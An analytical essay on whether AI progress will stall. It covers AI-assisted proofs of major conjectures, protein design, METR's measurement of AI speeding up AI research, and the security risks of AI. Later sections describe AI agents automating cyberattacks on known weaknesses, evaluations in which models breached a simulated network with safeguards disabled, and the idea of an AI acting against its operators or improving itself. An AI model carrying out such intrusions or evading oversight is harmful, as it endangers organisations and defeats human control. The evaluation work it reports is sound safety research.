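The zeta function starts from the sum 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which Bernhard Riemann extended to complex values of *s*. It equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1, and these zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spaced. In 1859, Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros have real part 1/2.

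Claude's first contribution came in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It failed but proved a weaker result about the zeta function, which Anthropic called an unintended byproduct. Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the argument, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean proof. The paper names Claude as its author and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

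The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". His comment is unusually direct support for the view that a model can have an original idea, because he is a leading expert outside the company and Sumner could not have supplied the mathematics. Anthropic described the result more modestly, as an example of how AI can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

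The full proof followed on November 20, and this time an expert had worked on it throughout. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since his student days. His account begins with Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, showing that a curve does not have too many points over a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times at each point. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero of multiplicity *m*, there can be at most *d*/*m* points, and a larger *m* gives a better bound.

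Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. There they replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, known operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. To study the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

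*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out the argument in three steps:

1. The chains of lifts, with other tools from modern number theory, give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes up to *x*, after subtracting their expected size. The limit is only slightly larger than √*x*, and it holds throughout arbitrarily late ranges of *x*.
2. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would push the sums above that limit somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists.
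3. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Almost all of the difficulty lies in the first step. Alpöge wrote that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics it uses and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So he set the direction, and Claude supplied much of what made it work.

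OpenAI's system also contributed. The timeline in Alpöge's statement begins on October 6 with a determinant based on Stepanov's method. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies this as an OpenAI announcement. The proof was finished within six weeks. A mathematician therefore found at least one idea from an AI-generated result useful enough to build on, which is close to RAND's standard for a conceptual discovery.

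### Checking the proof and understanding it

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein ran the code through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof, and through a second kernel that other programmers had written independently. Both accepted it. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed by the next day that the code proves the hypothesis as the library already stated it, rather than a subtly different statement.

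Nobody could explain the proof, though. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein used AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, but the draft still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

It's therefore too early to say how many new concepts the proof contains. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize problems like this one because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls the remark and concludes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to judge whether it contains either. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity,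 and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on a very early look the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. That suggests a new connection more than a new type of mathematics. If so, Claude combined existing work in a way that people who knew that work had missed.

The proof's length is weak evidence either way. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Six kernels accepted it. Most of the original 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, and whatever ideas the proof contains should be easier to find in the shorter version.

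### Exotic spheres and fluid equations

For the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, mathematicians could already say more about where the ideas came from. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and higher-dimensional spheres are defined the same way. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched continuously into the other. A stricter comparison also requires the stretching to be smooth, without creases. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) recounts that Michael Freedman settled the continuous version in four dimensions in 1982. The smooth version, which remained open, asks whether every four-dimensional space that matches the sphere continuously also matches it smoothly.

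In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model built spaces that match the sphere continuously and showed that they do not match it smoothly. The usual way to tell two spaces apart is with an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, so spaces with different values don't match. The model used one kind of invariant from knot theory and another that counts solutions, called monopoles, to equations that originated in physics.

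Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised the first approach. It follows a programme Morrison had helped develop and uses "lasagna modules", an invariant that Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich in a 2022 paper. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, the model constructed surfaces from pairs of parallel tori and proved that they are independent in these modules. People had invented the concept and suspected that it might settle the question, and the model found the examples and carried out the argument.

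The Lean proof uses the monopoles instead. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that this proof shows one exotic sphere exists. The papers accompanying the proof argue that there are infinitely many. Morrison has started a public project to put the lasagna argument into Lean as well.

Recent work on fluids also followed human plans. The Navier–Stokes and Euler equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. In September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with substantial help from AI, proved that it can for several of these equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explained that they had extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds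 small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof for Navier–Stokes without an outside force also used an approach that experts had expected to work. They computed an approximate solution that keeps its shape as it shrinks, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

OpenAI announced its own solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. Outsiders cannot determine how much the solution drew on other people's unpublished work unless the company releases the prompts and the record of the model's attempts.

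Even a complete Lean proof may not reveal the ideas behind a result. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written proof released with it. The theorem is still true, since Lean accepted a proof. But someone who studied the written proof to learn how the problem was solved would be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked.

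### Protein designs

Protein designs are tested by laboratory experiments rather than by a proof checker. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein, so biologists try to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, usually with specialised models. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do this by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News, which was summarising a report in *Nature*.

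That rate is useful in a laboratory that can test many candidates, though it would be hopeless for a proof. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance that at least one will bind. Specialised models helped the model supply sequences and choose candidates, and people picked the targets and knew what success would look like. The designs are new results outside mathematics, but they involve no new concept of how proteins work.

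### Counting discoveries

A list of famous successes can mislead, because companies choose what to announce. OpenAI's August 2026 release contained solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Finding each solution cost less than $2,000 at the company's prices. People then worked with the same model to turn the arguments into papers, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

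Testing AI systems on a fixed list of problems shows their failures as well as their successes. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to the ten problems of a test called First Proof. Four systems between them earned a passing grade on seven of the problems, Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (The Washington Post).

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) applies the same idea to all of mathematics, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record was four in one year. Frequent mention measures a problem's fame, not its depth, and AI companies have good reasons to attack famous problems first. But they can't have produced this total by choosing easy problems that nobody cared about.

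djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. If it did, brute search might explain much of its success, since one example is enough to refute a general claim. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The suspicion was wrong. It would have proved little anyway, because a counterexample such as an exotic sphere can need hundreds of pages of argument to show that it is one.

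METR's August note takes a broader approach. It ignores individual claims of credit and looks for a change in the overall rate of discovery around January 2026. The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit:

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | June 24 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | August 5 |
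| Firefox | 210 | 342 | August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | August 11 |

For OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws. For Microsoft, only 26 reports credited AI, but the company may not record how each flaw was found. The number of more severe flaws rose less than the number of minor ones, and the number that attackers are known to have used rose much more slowly than the total.

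METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Combinatorics papers on the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743 a month, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. METR also checked several older lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped solve in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, for which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. METR called this evidence weak. The count predates the autumn results, which have made the acceleration unmistakable.

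Optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient methods, showed no clear change. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and METR could not attribute any of the gain to AI. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the progress. METR found this puzzling, because optimisation problems have exact scores and AlphaEvolve had seemed well suited to them. One explanation is that people have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Another is that AI companies have reason to keep better algorithms secret. Google DeepMind did disclose that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important operation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

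The October results for the Fourier transform and multiplication are major advances in this area, but they reduce the number of steps for very large inputs and may not speed up any program that people use. AI can therefore make major discoveries in a field without yet changing the pace of its everyday progress, so METR's finding is still a reason for caution.

### Whether the systems have insight

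Wyeth's claim was defensible when he made it, but it is now false. Models built with pretraining and reinforcement learning have answered questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, and some of the answers contradicted what the experts believed. The second premise of the plateau argument, that optimising scores yields no fundamental insight, is therefore false if insight means new results. Gwern's explanation has held up better, since the successes came once companies were willing to spend heavily on search. But the successes mostly came from working hard on one problem, not from the idle wandering Gwern had in mind.

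A defender of the premise can still argue, as in the discussion of concept formation, that a machine might combine existing ideas better than anyone and never produce one of its own. The evidence is mixed. People invented the lasagna modules and developed the approach to fluids, but Maynard credited Claude with a real idea, and Alpöge built on OpenAI's determinant. All theorems also follow from axioms that people already accept, so in one sense no mathematician has ever gone beyond recombination, and a standard that excluded Claude for this reason would also exclude Riemann.

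The choice of problems gives the objection more support, because people posed nearly every problem in this record, some more than a century ago. In mathematics, a good question can matter more than its answer. Claude's August theorem is a partial exception, since nobody had asked for that result. But it was a useful byproduct of a failed proof, which is a much smaller achievement than setting a research programme that other people follow for decades.

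Most of these successes also come from fields where a computer can check the work. The protein designs show that laboratory tests can also do the checking, at greater cost, but neither method can establish whether a theory of history or a business strategy is sound. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. More discoveries in mathematics can't refute that argument, because mathematical work is verifiable.

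New concepts are also slower to recognise than solved problems. Lean can verify a proof in hours, but the value of a definition becomes clear when other people use it, which may take years. Tao worries that AI could interfere with this process. Early in September, before the fluid results, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes question has little direct physical application, and that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. McBurnett quotes his view that mathematicians should care less about being first to a proof and more about finding the "right proof". Human understanding is not essential to the plateau argument, however, because another AI system can build on a correct result that no person has understood.

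## Studies of how AI research itself advances

The plateau argument is also about researchers' insight into how to build AI, and the discoveries described so far are poor evidence about that. A model that proves theorems could still be the last big success of a method near its limit. Further progress would then require a better method, and some researchers think the field has become bad at looking for one.

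### Ideas that score badly at first

*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that research works like exaptation in biology, where a trait that evolved for one function later serves another. Some bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. In research, Riemann's non-Euclidean geometry had no physical application in 1854, but general relativity depended on it sixty years later. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw images quickly, and the same chips later made it practical to train large neural networks.

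Their argument runs:

1. Some valuable ideas look weak at first, because the use that will make them valuable doesn't exist yet.
2. Such ideas pay off only if somebody keeps them alive until then.
3. When benchmark scores decide which work gets published and funded, researchers drop ideas that score badly.
4. The field therefore loses ideas it would have needed later.

A new method also has to compete with an old one that people have spent years tuning. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until neural systems began to outperform them in about 2014. Benjamin Recht, quoted by Lotfi and colleagues, compares machine learning to a vast genetic algorithm that pursues goals where hill climbing works and ignores the rest. His comparison is close to Marcus's fear of a local minimum.

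Lotfi and colleagues make this case with historical examples and don't try to measure how much the field has lost. Their examples are all ideas that survived, since nobody can list the ones that didn't. Some examples also have other explanations. Neural translation needed more computing power and data than anyone had in 1997, so it might have been just as late without benchmarks. A conference accepted the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, later an important way of generating images, although one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough.

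Despite their title, they also accept that benchmark scores tracked real progress while the goal was to make machines behave intelligently. They worry mainly that scores may not track progress towards making those machines safe and interpretable, where people have to decide what success means. If they are right, chasing scores could produce very capable systems without the insight needed to control them, rather than a plateau before AI becomes dangerous.

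### Benchmarks that revealed better methods

Until the late 1980s, AI researchers had competing theories of intelligence and no agreed way to compare them. DARPA (the American defence research agency) and other funders then pushed the field towards shared datasets and automatic scoring. Researchers could then win support for an unfashionable method by showing that it scored better.

The best-known case is ImageNet, an annual contest in which each system got five guesses at what a photograph showed. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the photographs, while the runner-up failed on 26.2%. Most computer-vision researchers had considered neural networks a dead end, but the size of that gap changed their minds within a few years. Recht's retest showed that the gains that followed were real.

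The transformer has a similar history. Its designers presented it in 2017 as a translation system, and their main evidence was that it beat the best previous scores on standard translation tests. This attempt to improve scores on a narrow task produced the basis of nearly every modern language model. Lotfi and colleagues use the same history as an example of exaptation, in which something developed for one purpose is used for another. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, came from translation research, whose community had its own problems and standards, and DeepMind later adapted it to predict the shapes of proteins. Both readings are right, since translation researchers were trying to raise benchmark scores, but on a different benchmark from everybody else. The number of different benchmarks may therefore matter more than how much researchers care about them.

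### Whether attention has narrowed

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the loss of variety in research. They collected 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract, counted how often each keyword appeared, and calculated the Gini coefficient of the counts, a measure economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all appearances. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, when the transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025.

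AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% over the same years. Some of the increase may therefore come from AI growing faster than the rest of computer science, not from AI researchers converging on fewer ideas. Only convergence within AI would support the plateau argument.

Lu and colleagues found 918,862 cases of researchers changing their main subfield, and 54% of the moves ended in AI. That share doesn't measure AI's net gain, because researchers also leave AI. If the other 46% of moves were all out of AI, the net flow into AI would be only about 8% of all moves. The true net flow could be much larger, but the 54% figure alone doesn't establish that.

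Lu and colleagues also counted ideas, treating each noun in the abstracts as one idea. A noun enters the count when at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and leaves after three years below that level. The number of new nouns surged after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then fell back each time. Fitted curves suggest that each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field could sustain, but that the number in use later fell below this limit, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The count may have started to fall again since language models took off in 2022, though the researchers say the period is too short to be sure. They saw the same cycle in structural biology.

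Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that nouns are a poor stand-in for ideas because researchers can describe a new method in familiar words. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary nouns long before 2017, so the study's noun-based method would almost certainly have missed the most important idea of the period. Popular AI adds that the study cannot separate the transformer's influence from the effects of money and computing power, which grew at the same time, and that it leaves out unpublished research in industry. This omission is serious because the leading companies now keep many of their best methods secret.

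AI capabilities also improved faster during the years when attention was supposedly narrowing. This doesn't refute Lu and colleagues, whose claim is about the next breakthrough. They think breakthroughs come from recombining ideas that the dominant approach has not yet absorbed, so a field that converges completely runs out of ideas to recombine.

Evidence from science as a whole complicates that theory. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) measured how disruptive 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020 were, with a disruptive paper usually defined as one that later researchers cite without citing the work it built on. Papers that combined knowledge from more distant fields tended to be less disruptive. Among 3,382 papers with both a preprint and a published version, versions with more unusual combinations were also less disruptive. If recombination mostly extends existing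 ideas, losing some variety may do less damage than Lu and colleagues fear. But the paper also suggests that current AI, which is very good at recombination, may struggle to replace a dominant approach.

### Large ideas and small ones

How much the field needs breakthroughs depends on where its past gains came from. According to an influential estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tested important innovations in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Even with other improvements from the literature, the total was less than a hundredfold.

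Most of the missing gain depended on scale. When the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The exact split is uncertain because the extrapolation is long, but the result suggests that this one change, whose value was hard to see in small experiments, contributed more than all the others combined.

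By contrast, Patel and Han's comparison, which started in 2019 when transformers were already standard, found that better data had contributed more than better training recipes, and that both improved through many modest steps. So the field can advance for years on small improvements, though it is less clear whether it can do so indefinitely. An idea as valuable as the transformer might also look unimpressive to a university group that can afford only small tests.

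### How long a new paradigm would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who think current methods will never reach human-level AI shouldn't take comfort from that. In his view, AI companies concentrate on scaling because it still works, and if it stopped working, they would all immediately start searching for an alternative.

That search would have far more money and researchers than any earlier one, as well as advantages that neural translation lacked in 1997. A new method that ran on the same chips could use existing data centers immediately, and existing models could write its code and run its experiments. OpenAI's o1 is a partial precedent, because it arrived as pretraining was running into trouble, but it extended the current paradigm rather than replacing it.

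The main objection is that more researchers don't necessarily explore more directions. Lu and colleagues warn that when thousands of researchers adopt the same approach, they leave most of the alternatives unexplored. A crisis might lead them to try different alternatives, or they might all switch to the first one that looked promising. And if Byrnes is right that imitation can't produce a system that keeps learning, developers may need a different kind of learning algorithm. Nobody knows how to estimate how long it would take to find one.

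Suppose new paradigms arrive at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of at least one in the next five years is then 39%, or 63% if extra effort halves the average wait. Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm would be little protection, but even with the shorter wait, these assumptions give a 37% chance of a stall lasting five years or more.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

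AI systems might themselves speed up AI research. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They then compared the rate at which Anthropic's capability index had risen since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

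| Basis of the estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic fits its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The apparent pace also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

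METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If the pace is 1.9 times the old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. The public evidence is mostly scores on increasingly saturated benchmarks with clear answers. It is good evidence that progress on such tasks has not stalled,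 but much weaker evidence about anything else.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Its most important finding for the question of insight is that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI at Anthropic was therefore mostly helping people carry out and test ideas faster. That would still speed up a search for a new paradigm, since most candidates fail and each has to be tried.

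OpenAI's figures also show AI doing much of the routine work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the set of tasks wasn't fixed. If staff gave the agents harder work as they improved, the doubling understates the improvement.

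### What a doubled pace implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows step by step why doubling the pace of progress would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

AI capabilities depend on training compute and training efficiency. If the two had contributed equally to past progress, and compute grew no faster than before, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Efficiency depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. She estimates that the increase needed is between about 4 and 9 times. Because faster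 progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about 10 times, though she says it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their internal models speed them up about 12 times.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. Tripling the rate would take only about 5 times the labour if labour mattered more than compute, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but about 39 times if the exponent were 0.3. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

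### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026 before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but argues that this effect is too weak to cause runaway progress. He thinks that impressive gains in what AI can do bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that each further advance takes more resources than the last. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

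In a simplified example, a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 2%, which brings a further 0.4%, and so on, but the total never exceeds 12.5%. If this feedback were five times stronger, each improvement would bring another of equal size, and the process would continue by itself.

Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic, because METR found one within six weeks of his writing it. Cotra also accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but reaches a very different conclusion. She argues that models will speed up researchers more and more as they improve, and that simply extending the trend would give superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation rests on about a year of data from one company. So far, the data fit both a one-time increase in pace and the start of runaway acceleration. Naam asks for better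 data and acknowledges that he could be wrong.

The two disagree about whether progress will explode, but neither expects it to stall. Naam expects AI to improve very fast compared with nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion but doubts it matters much, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman at most things anyway.

Progress can keep its pace as ideas become harder to find, as long as research effort grows. In chipmaking, the standard example, maintaining the usual rate of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, and the industry hired them. Naam's most troubling suggestion for AI is that maintaining the present pace may require better AI. If so, AI's help is already making up for ideas becoming harder to find, and progress would slow if models stopped becoming more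 useful to the people who build them.

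## Evidence on whether dangerous capabilities need new insight

A stall in AI progress would make people safer only if it came before AI could do serious harm. According to the plateau argument, it will come before then because dangerous capabilities need fundamental insight, but only some of them do.

People can misuse AI to do harm with existing knowledge, which requires no new insight. For example, a criminal might use it to break into a company's network by a well-known technique. AI might also make possible something that nobody yet knows how to do, such as building a weapon based on undiscovered science, and this would require new insight by definition. An AI system can also do harm by acting on its own, against the wishes of the people who run it. Whether that requires new insight depends on what the system would have to do to cause harm.

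In September, Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that AI doesn't have to match people at everything to become very dangerous, because it "just needs to surpass enough" human abilities. Pachocki adds that current training improves skills faster when they are easy to measure, so a model can be far better than people at one harmful activity while remaining poor at much else. The general point is hard to dispute, but the essay doesn't specify which abilities would be enough, and some dangers may require the ability to invent. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which sells these models, and so has a reason to stress how capable they are, although the essay ends by hoping that companies will slow down.

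### Familiar weaknesses, attacked faster

Cybersecurity offers the most evidence, because attacks are common and government agencies track them. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that lets a language model carry out many steps of an attack without a person directing each one. Security professionals had built such software to test defences, and attackers combined it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these programs was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission.

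The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. The tools were still a serious help because they work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Suppose that one organisation in a hundred has some familiar weakness. On average, a person who examines 50 organisations a month will find a way into one every two months, while software that applies the same knowledge to 5,000 organisations a month will find a way into 50 each month.

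So this kind of harm does not require new insight. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had made the same point on November 3, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

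AI was helping to discover many more flaws, but at that time experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number that attackers exploited. This is compatible with the rise in attacks the agency reported three weeks later if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses that organisations had never fixed. The agency's warning included no count of attacks, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was. The current tools are also easy to detect, and any stealthier ones may have gone unnoticed.

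Supporters of the plateau argument can fairly reply that defenders don't need new insight either, since the NCSC believes ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But those practices are years old, and many organisations still don't follow them. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, expects AI to favour attackers for now, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a mistake by an automated defence could shut down the business it was protecting.

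### Better-defended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can break into a network that does follow many good practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the results:

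| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

AISI reported that both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier simulations. Finding a previously unknown way into a network is a new result, but it need not involve a new concept, because a model can do it by recognising a known kind of mistake in an unfamiliar place.

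GPT-6 Astra was less successful in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured whether models could find previously unknown flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite. Perhaps those challenges need an idea that current models can't produce, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's network could have been explained the same way, and its successor succeeded there every time.

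OpenAI now puts Astra in the highest cybersecurity risk category of its safety framework, the first model it has placed there. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model qualifies if it can independently produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out an entire attack on a difficult target, given only a general goal.

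AISI's simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team was watching, the network was smaller than those of most large companies, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards.

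### Weaknesses in cryptography

The danger to cryptography did depend on new findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Much cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. A new mathematical method could make one of these calculations practical to reverse, even if programmers had followed the design perfectly. The companies said these weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics", so an organisation that had installed every update would still have had them.

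Defenders already have a replacement in post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies said the US government's standards for it are unaffected. Both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

The seriousness of the weaknesses is unclear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US government notices from December 2. Three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". They could both be right, since a weakness can endanger secrets that must be kept for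 decades without putting most people at risk today.

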